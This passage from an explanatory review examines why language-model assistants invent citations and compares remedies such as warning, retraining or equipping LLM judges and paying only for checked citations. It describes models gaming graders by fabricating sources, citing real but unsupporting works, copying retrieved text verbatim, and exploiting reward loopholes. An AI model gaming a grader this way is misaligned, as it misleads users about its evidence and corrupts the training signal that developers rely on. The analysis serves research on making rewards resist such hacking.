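The last premise is that a model without a real source will invent one. The models often did this when asked for sources, but they also often declined when the prompt encouraged it. Naboulsi found further evidence that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the inventions by training a simple classifier on the internal activations of the final Tülu 3 8B model. Given one real and one fabricated citation from questions it hadn't seen, the classifier rated the fabricated one as more likely to be fake 89% of the time. The estimated difficulty of the question predicted almost nothing. So the model's activations contained information that could have helped it decide when to abstain. This doesn't show that the model knew a citation was fake, and a classifier trained on general true and false statements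 did no better than chance on citations.

Inventing a work is also only one way to earn a citation bonus from a grader that doesn't check. A model could instead cite a famous real paper that has nothing to do with the claim, and the citation would survive a quick search. Naboulsi considered these unsupporting citations a clearer sign of reward hacking than fabricated ones, because they show that the model can recall a real work. But the checker never labeled a citation as unsupporting, so the study couldn't measure them. A model trained with such graders might produce many unsupporting citations and few fabricated ones, and it would look honest by Naboulsi's measurements.

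Rewards for citing plausibly explain part of why assistants invent citations, especially the increase in citing during preference optimisation. Obedience and imitation explain more of what Naboulsi observed than rewards do, and missing knowledge explains why so many of the citations are false.

### The missing experiment

Naboulsi compared models at different stages of training, but each stage changes many things besides the reward for citations. Showing that the reward causes fabrication would require training matched models that differ only in how the reward treats citations. They would start from the same checkpoint and use the same questions, with no search tool. One possible design has three runs:

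| Training run | Real citation | Invented citation | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked bonus | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked bonus | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the unchecked bonus produced clearly more fabrication than no bonus, the reward would be a cause. If all the runs invented sources equally often, the fabrication would more likely come from the starting checkpoint. The researchers would need to report fabrications per citation as well as per answer, or a model that merely cites more would seem more prone to inventing sources. They would also need several runs of each kind, since training the same model twice can give different results.

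Testing whether obedience explains the invented citations would take one more run, which gives the unchecked bonus only when the user asks for sources. A model from that run should invent citations on request but not otherwise. If the run with a general bonus led a model to invent citations even when nobody had asked for them, obedience couldn't explain those. Because most of the rise in Naboulsi's study came with supervised fine-tuning, a parallel experiment should vary the worked examples, for instance by removing the citations from half of them.

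The closest published work seems to be a side experiment by Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) in *DR Tulu*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long answers with citations. An LLM judge scored the answers against question-specific criteria, and a separate reward encouraged citations that support the claims they accompany. The researchers split one training run into two branches and turned off the citation reward in one of them. The two branches performed about equally well.

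This comparison has the right structure for the missing experiment, but it can't settle whether rewards for citing explain invented citations. The model could search for sources, so it rarely needed to invent one, and it was rewarded for citations that supported its claims rather than for simply including citations. The comparison also measured overall performance, not invented references. Both branches had the same training up to the split, so they shared any citation habits learned before then.

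Shao and colleagues mention a different way to exploit a citation reward, in which a model copies retrieved text word for word so that its citations match its claims perfectly. Their system can add criteria during training that penalise this copying. So a model can exploit even a reward that depends on the source, although the result is a badly written answer with real references.

Other researchers have changed rewards to study reward hacking in general. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic by Qi and co-authors, who trained a model in 80 environments chosen for being easy to exploit. Its misbehaviour spread well beyond those environments. This result makes it more plausible that a habit learned from careless grading could appear on questions of every kind, as fabrication did in Naboulsi's data, but the experiment didn't involve citations.

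## Ways to make judges and rewards resist false authority

Developers can stop rewarding invented citations without first working out why assistants produce them. They can warn the judge about authority cues, hide the cues from it, retrain it or give it a search tool. In training, they can withhold the reward for a citation until a program or a model has checked it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but often by adding the cues only to wrong answers, which favours any judge that avoids answers with citations.

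### Warning the judge

The simplest remedy is to add a few sentences of warning to the judge's prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* compared such a warning with two methods that make the judge reconsider. The test used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the wrong answers to include one or two invented citations and some scholarly jargon, without changing their claims. Three judges then had to pick the correct answer from each pair, shown in random order.

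The standard prompt already contained instructions to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias. The warning named authority bias, explained that fake citations don't make an answer more correct, and ended with an instruction to ignore the "presence or absence of references". In the two other methods, the judge first gave a verdict under the standard prompt, a critic looked for signs of authority bias in it, and the judge decided again after reading the critique. The critic was either the judge itself or RBD-8B, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in verdicts.

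| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | RBD-8B as critic | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 61.8% | 65.6% |

The warning worked best for all three judges, though self-critique came within half a point of it for gpt-oss-120b. A general request for objectivity evidently wasn't enough. Naming the bias also helped in self-critique. When the critic looked for "any systematic bias" instead of a named type, Claude's accuracy rose only to 80.8%.

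Claude made 106 errors under the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-critique corrected 28, although the totals imply that the warning also made three correct verdicts wrong. When self-critique failed, the critic typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but attributed the judge's choice to the answer's relevance rather than its authority. The critic's instructions probably contributed, because they required "clear, specific evidence" of bias and treated ambiguous cases as unbiased. Asking the critic whether the verdict was correct might have fixed more errors than asking why the judge had reached it.

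These results don't isolate the effect of citations, because Llama also rewrote the right answers to sound casual or hesitant. A judge might therefore compare a confident wrong answer that had citations with a right answer that ended "not totally sure though". The warning addressed both changes, since it included an instruction not to penalise an answer for sounding unsure.

Another test in the same study also used hesitant right answers, but its wrong answers were emphatic and had no citations. Under the standard prompt, Claude got 99.0% of these pairs right and the other two judges got 92% to 93%. Hesitancy alone therefore probably explains little of the much lower accuracy in the authority test, though the comparison is rough because the rewrites differed and neither test includes the original answers.

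The study also never put citations on right answers, so a warning that merely made judges more averse to citations would look like an improvement. The five judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested already moved away from invented citations without being warned. A judge that follows the warning faithfully ignores good references along with bad ones. It is unclear how well a warning works on questions without a clear factual answer. However, a warning adds very little to the running cost, while a critique adds two model calls to each verdict.

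### Hiding the cues

Removing an authority cue from a judge's input prevents the judge from responding to it. If the prompt contains a label such as "human expert", the evaluator can remove it, usually with no downside. A program can also delete reference lists, links and bracketed citations from an answer. Hou and colleagues removed inline citations this way, but only to measure how much content two answers shared, and their judges still saw the citations.

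Cues inside a sentence are harder to remove. For example, the false answer about phone charging attributes its claim to "Sokolov et al." in the main clause, so a model would have to rewrite the sentence and might change the claim. Removing a claim of expertise can also remove relevant information, such as when someone asks what a job is like and a person who did it answers.

Researchers don't seem to have directly tested removing citations before judging as a remedy for authority bias, but some of its drawbacks are predictable. A judge that sees no citations would rate an answer with a dozen well-chosen sources the same as that answer without any. In the ResearchQA data, though, people who could open the sources favoured varied citations and marked down reference lists that didn't match the text. The judge also couldn't penalise fabricated references. If a developer used it to train an assistant,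 the reward would neither encourage nor discourage invented citations, so the assistant could keep whatever citation habits it already had.

A compromise is to have one judge score the substance without the citations and a separate checker score the citations. This prevents a persuasive reference from making a weak argument look better, but the evaluator must decide how to weight the two scores.

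### Training the judge

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured the authority bias of 18 existing judges before training its own. A model rewrote 380 pairs of answers, adding authority cues to the worse answer and removing them from the better one. The table shows how many of the judges' originally correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

| Type of judge | Number of judges | Correct verdicts overturned |
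|---|---|---|
| General models with a judging prompt | 7 | 3.1% to 28.2% |
| Models fine-tuned to write verdicts | 4 | 21.6% to 62.5% |
| Reward models | 7 | 3.5% to 12.4% |

The reward models resisted authority cues fairly well. Attractive formatting affected them more, overturning 20% to 50% of their correct verdicts. The four fine-tuned judges did badly, so training a model to judge doesn't by itself make it resistant, although these were small models and might have done badly anyway.

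GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers for the training data, with subtle errors and prominent cues such as citations or confident phrasing. A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B was first trained to imitate examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the correct label. The share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without the extra data. Two reward models trained with similar data ended at 12.2% and 9.3%, compared with 33.3% and 31.2% after ordinary training. These figures pool all 12 biases in the study, so the improvement for authority alone could be larger or smaller.

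The training may also have over-corrected. The Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.1% on the original pairs and from 61.4% to 77.4% on the pairs with added cues. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both sets, so the higher score on the pairs with cues suggests that the judge had learned to treat cues as signs of a bad answer. That rule worked in the training data, where the answers written to display a cue were always wrong, but it would penalise a correct answer with a good reference.

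Properly matched training pairs should keep a judge from learning to favor or avoid citations. A developer could attach the same citation to the right answer, the wrong answer, both or neither, and keep the label the same each time, so that the citation doesn't predict the label. But a judge trained this way learns to disregard citations even when they are good evidence. To teach it to tell real citations from invented ones, the developer would have to supply the sources or a checker's findings.

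Retraining also has practical drawbacks. The Qwen judge scored 49.7% on JudgeBench, a general test of judging ability, after training with the extra data, compared with 53.4% after the same training without it. Its score on RewardBench hardly changed. Developers also need access to a model's weights to retrain it, which rules out many commercial judges.

### Giving the judge a search tool

A judge with a search tool has less need to rely on how credible an answer looks. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) added web search and code execution to existing judges. A model first decides which tools suit the two answers. For factual text, the system splits each answer into single claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and searches the web for support. A model then uses the results to pick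 the better answer. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the ordinary judge.

The main factual test used pairs of long answers, one of which contained errors that the researchers had added. Search raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge with a very simple prompt from 63% to 81%. A more detailed prompt, which had GPT-4o write its own answer before judging, reached 78% without any tools and 80% with search. A better prompt therefore gave most of the benefit of search. This may not hold for fabricated citations, because writing an answer first can help a judge detect a false claim but does little to show whether an unfamiliar paper exists.

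Results in other areas varied. With the detailed prompt, code execution raised accuracy on hard programming problems from 38% to 72%. On simple programming tasks, which the judges already handled well, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Results in mathematics were mixed, and accuracy on general questions fell by at most about 2%. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 errors by hand and found that the system had chosen the wrong tool in 9 of them.

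None of these tests used planted citations. The system checks claims, so it should catch a false claim with an invented source, but it could pass a true claim whose source doesn't exist. To catch that, the judge would have to treat the reference as a separate claim and look it up. A model still has to interpret the search results, and an impressive but unreliable web page could mislead it much as an impressive answer could.

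Search also adds a lot of work to each verdict. If two answers contain 20 claims each, comparing them takes at least 40 searches, plus the model calls to prepare the claims and read the results. Findeis and colleagues describe the tools as a trade-off and recommend also trying simpler changes to the judge.

### Paying only for checked citations

In training, the reward for a citation can depend on a check. The earlier calculation of when inventing a citation pays, with a bonus of b points and a penalty of c, extends to a checker that sees only some citations and makes mistakes. This illustration uses invented numbers. The checker examines a randomly chosen share q of all citations. It flags a fabricated citation that it examines with probability r, and wrongly flags a real one with probability f. The average rewards are

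fabricated citation: (1 − qr)b − qrc = b − qr(b + c)

real citation: (1 − qf)b − qfc = b − qf(b + c)

The chance of detecting a fabrication is now qr, so by the earlier rule fabrication stops paying when

qr > b/(b + c)

Suppose that b and c are both 1, that the checker catches 80% of the fabrications it examines (r = 0.8), and that it wrongly flags 20% of the real citations it examines (f = 0.2). The right-hand side is 0.5, so the developer has to check more than 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of citations. At that rate, a real citation earns 1 − 0.625 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.75. The table compares this with other choices.

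| Penalty (c) | Share checked (q) | Fabricated citation earns | Real citation earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | −3.00 | 0 |

A larger penalty makes fewer checks necessary. At the threshold, a real citation earns b(1 − f/r) whatever the penalty is, so raising c does not harm honest citing if the developer also checks less often. Combining a heavy penalty with frequent checks does harm it. With c = 4 and every citation checked, a real citation earns 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so a model gains nothing by citing a source it knows is real and loses on average if it has any doubt. It would probably learn to stop citing, which removes useful references along with fabrications. To keep honest citing worthwhile, b/(b + c) has to lie between qf and qr.

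False flags are unlikely to be spread evenly across works. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 5% of famous works and 50% of obscure ones. With b = c = 1 and every citation checked, a real citation earns 0.9 on average if the work is famous and nothing if it is obscure. Training would then favour famous works even where an obscure one fits better. The rate could also change during training, since the search-based checker that Naboulsi used failed to confirm some real works and became harsher over time.

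The reward also depends on what the checker verifies. If it confirms only that a work exists, a real citation that doesn't support the claim still earns the full b, and a model could collect b repeatedly by adding more such citations.

### Checked rewards in practice

Most recent training of this kind uses models that search before they answer. The system logs the passages it retrieves, so a program can confirm that a cited passage exists by finding its label in the log. This check almost never flags a real passage as nonexistent.

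One part of the citation reward in DR Tulu (Shao et al.) is the share of cited labels that match a stored passage. For another part, an LLM judge reads the passages cited for each claim and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim that needs a citation but lacks one also gets 0.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives support a weight of 0.6 and citation format 0.4. If its format score works like DR Tulu's, an answer whose citations all match real passages but support none of its claims still gets 40% of the maximum score. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s judging prompt also describes a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the source, which could encourage the word-for-word copying that Shao and colleagues had to penalise.

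*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) rewards evidence for each step of a search. A model breaks a complex question into single factual statements. A response earns credit for a statement only if it names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the statement, and other supported statements connect that statement to the final answer. This credit makes up 30% of the reward, and a response can earn it only if the final answer is correct.

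With the longer of two context limits, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 8 points higher across four search benchmarks than one rewarded only for correct answers. A 30-billion-parameter model gained 6 points. On a set of questions that all versions of the larger model had solved, its cited pages supported 6.6 of about 10 statements per question, compared with 5.3 when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't count invented citations, so the answers were better supported but didn't necessarily contain less fabrication.

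Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 links per answer so that a model couldn't gain by citing huge numbers of pages. Raising the weight of the citation credit to 50% made the results worse, and giving the credit to wrong answers as well as right ones made them worse still. The model that judged whether cited pages supported the statements agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 statements, but these came from only ten answers, written before reinforcement learning. The judge might be less accurate on answers from a model that has had thousands of chances to exploit its mistakes.

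In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for loopholes in a reward before using it in training. The original reward already penalised invented passage labels enough that inventing one did not increase the reward. But when the researchers replaced a citation with a real passage that the model had never retrieved, the altered answer scored at least as well as the original in 4.3% of cases. Picking the best-scoring of up to eight replacements raised this to 6.7%. With a stronger penalty for citing unretrieved passages, no altered answer scored as well as the original on any of the 593 questions.

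Adding many more penalties was less effective. With the larger set, 3.4% of the replacements still succeeded, because a new citation could trigger one penalty while removing another. The larger set also penalised about a quarter of the answers that followed the basic rules.

Liu and colleagues then trained one model with the original reward and one with the stronger penalty. With the penalty, citation precision was 2.0 percentage points higher and the rate of unsupported citations was 1.7 points lower. The penalty probably didn't cause much of this, because the violation appeared in only 18 of 58,368 training answers and they seem to have compared only one run of each kind. The model trained with the penalty didn't commit the violation less often, either. On one of the three benchmarks, the results also couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points in correct answers.

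*ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a stricter reward. A small model reads a passage with a missing citation, searches for papers and chooses one it retrieved. It receives the reward only if its choice matches the paper the passage's author cited. The model can't invent a source in this set-up, but it gets no reward for choosing an equally suitable paper, and the author's choice may not have been good.

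An assistant that answers from memory has no log of retrieved passages, so a checker would have to search the wider literature for its citations, which brings back the problem of false flags. A developer could instead reward only citations to documents the assistant has retrieved, but the assistant would then get no reward for citing a source it remembers correctly but can't retrieve.
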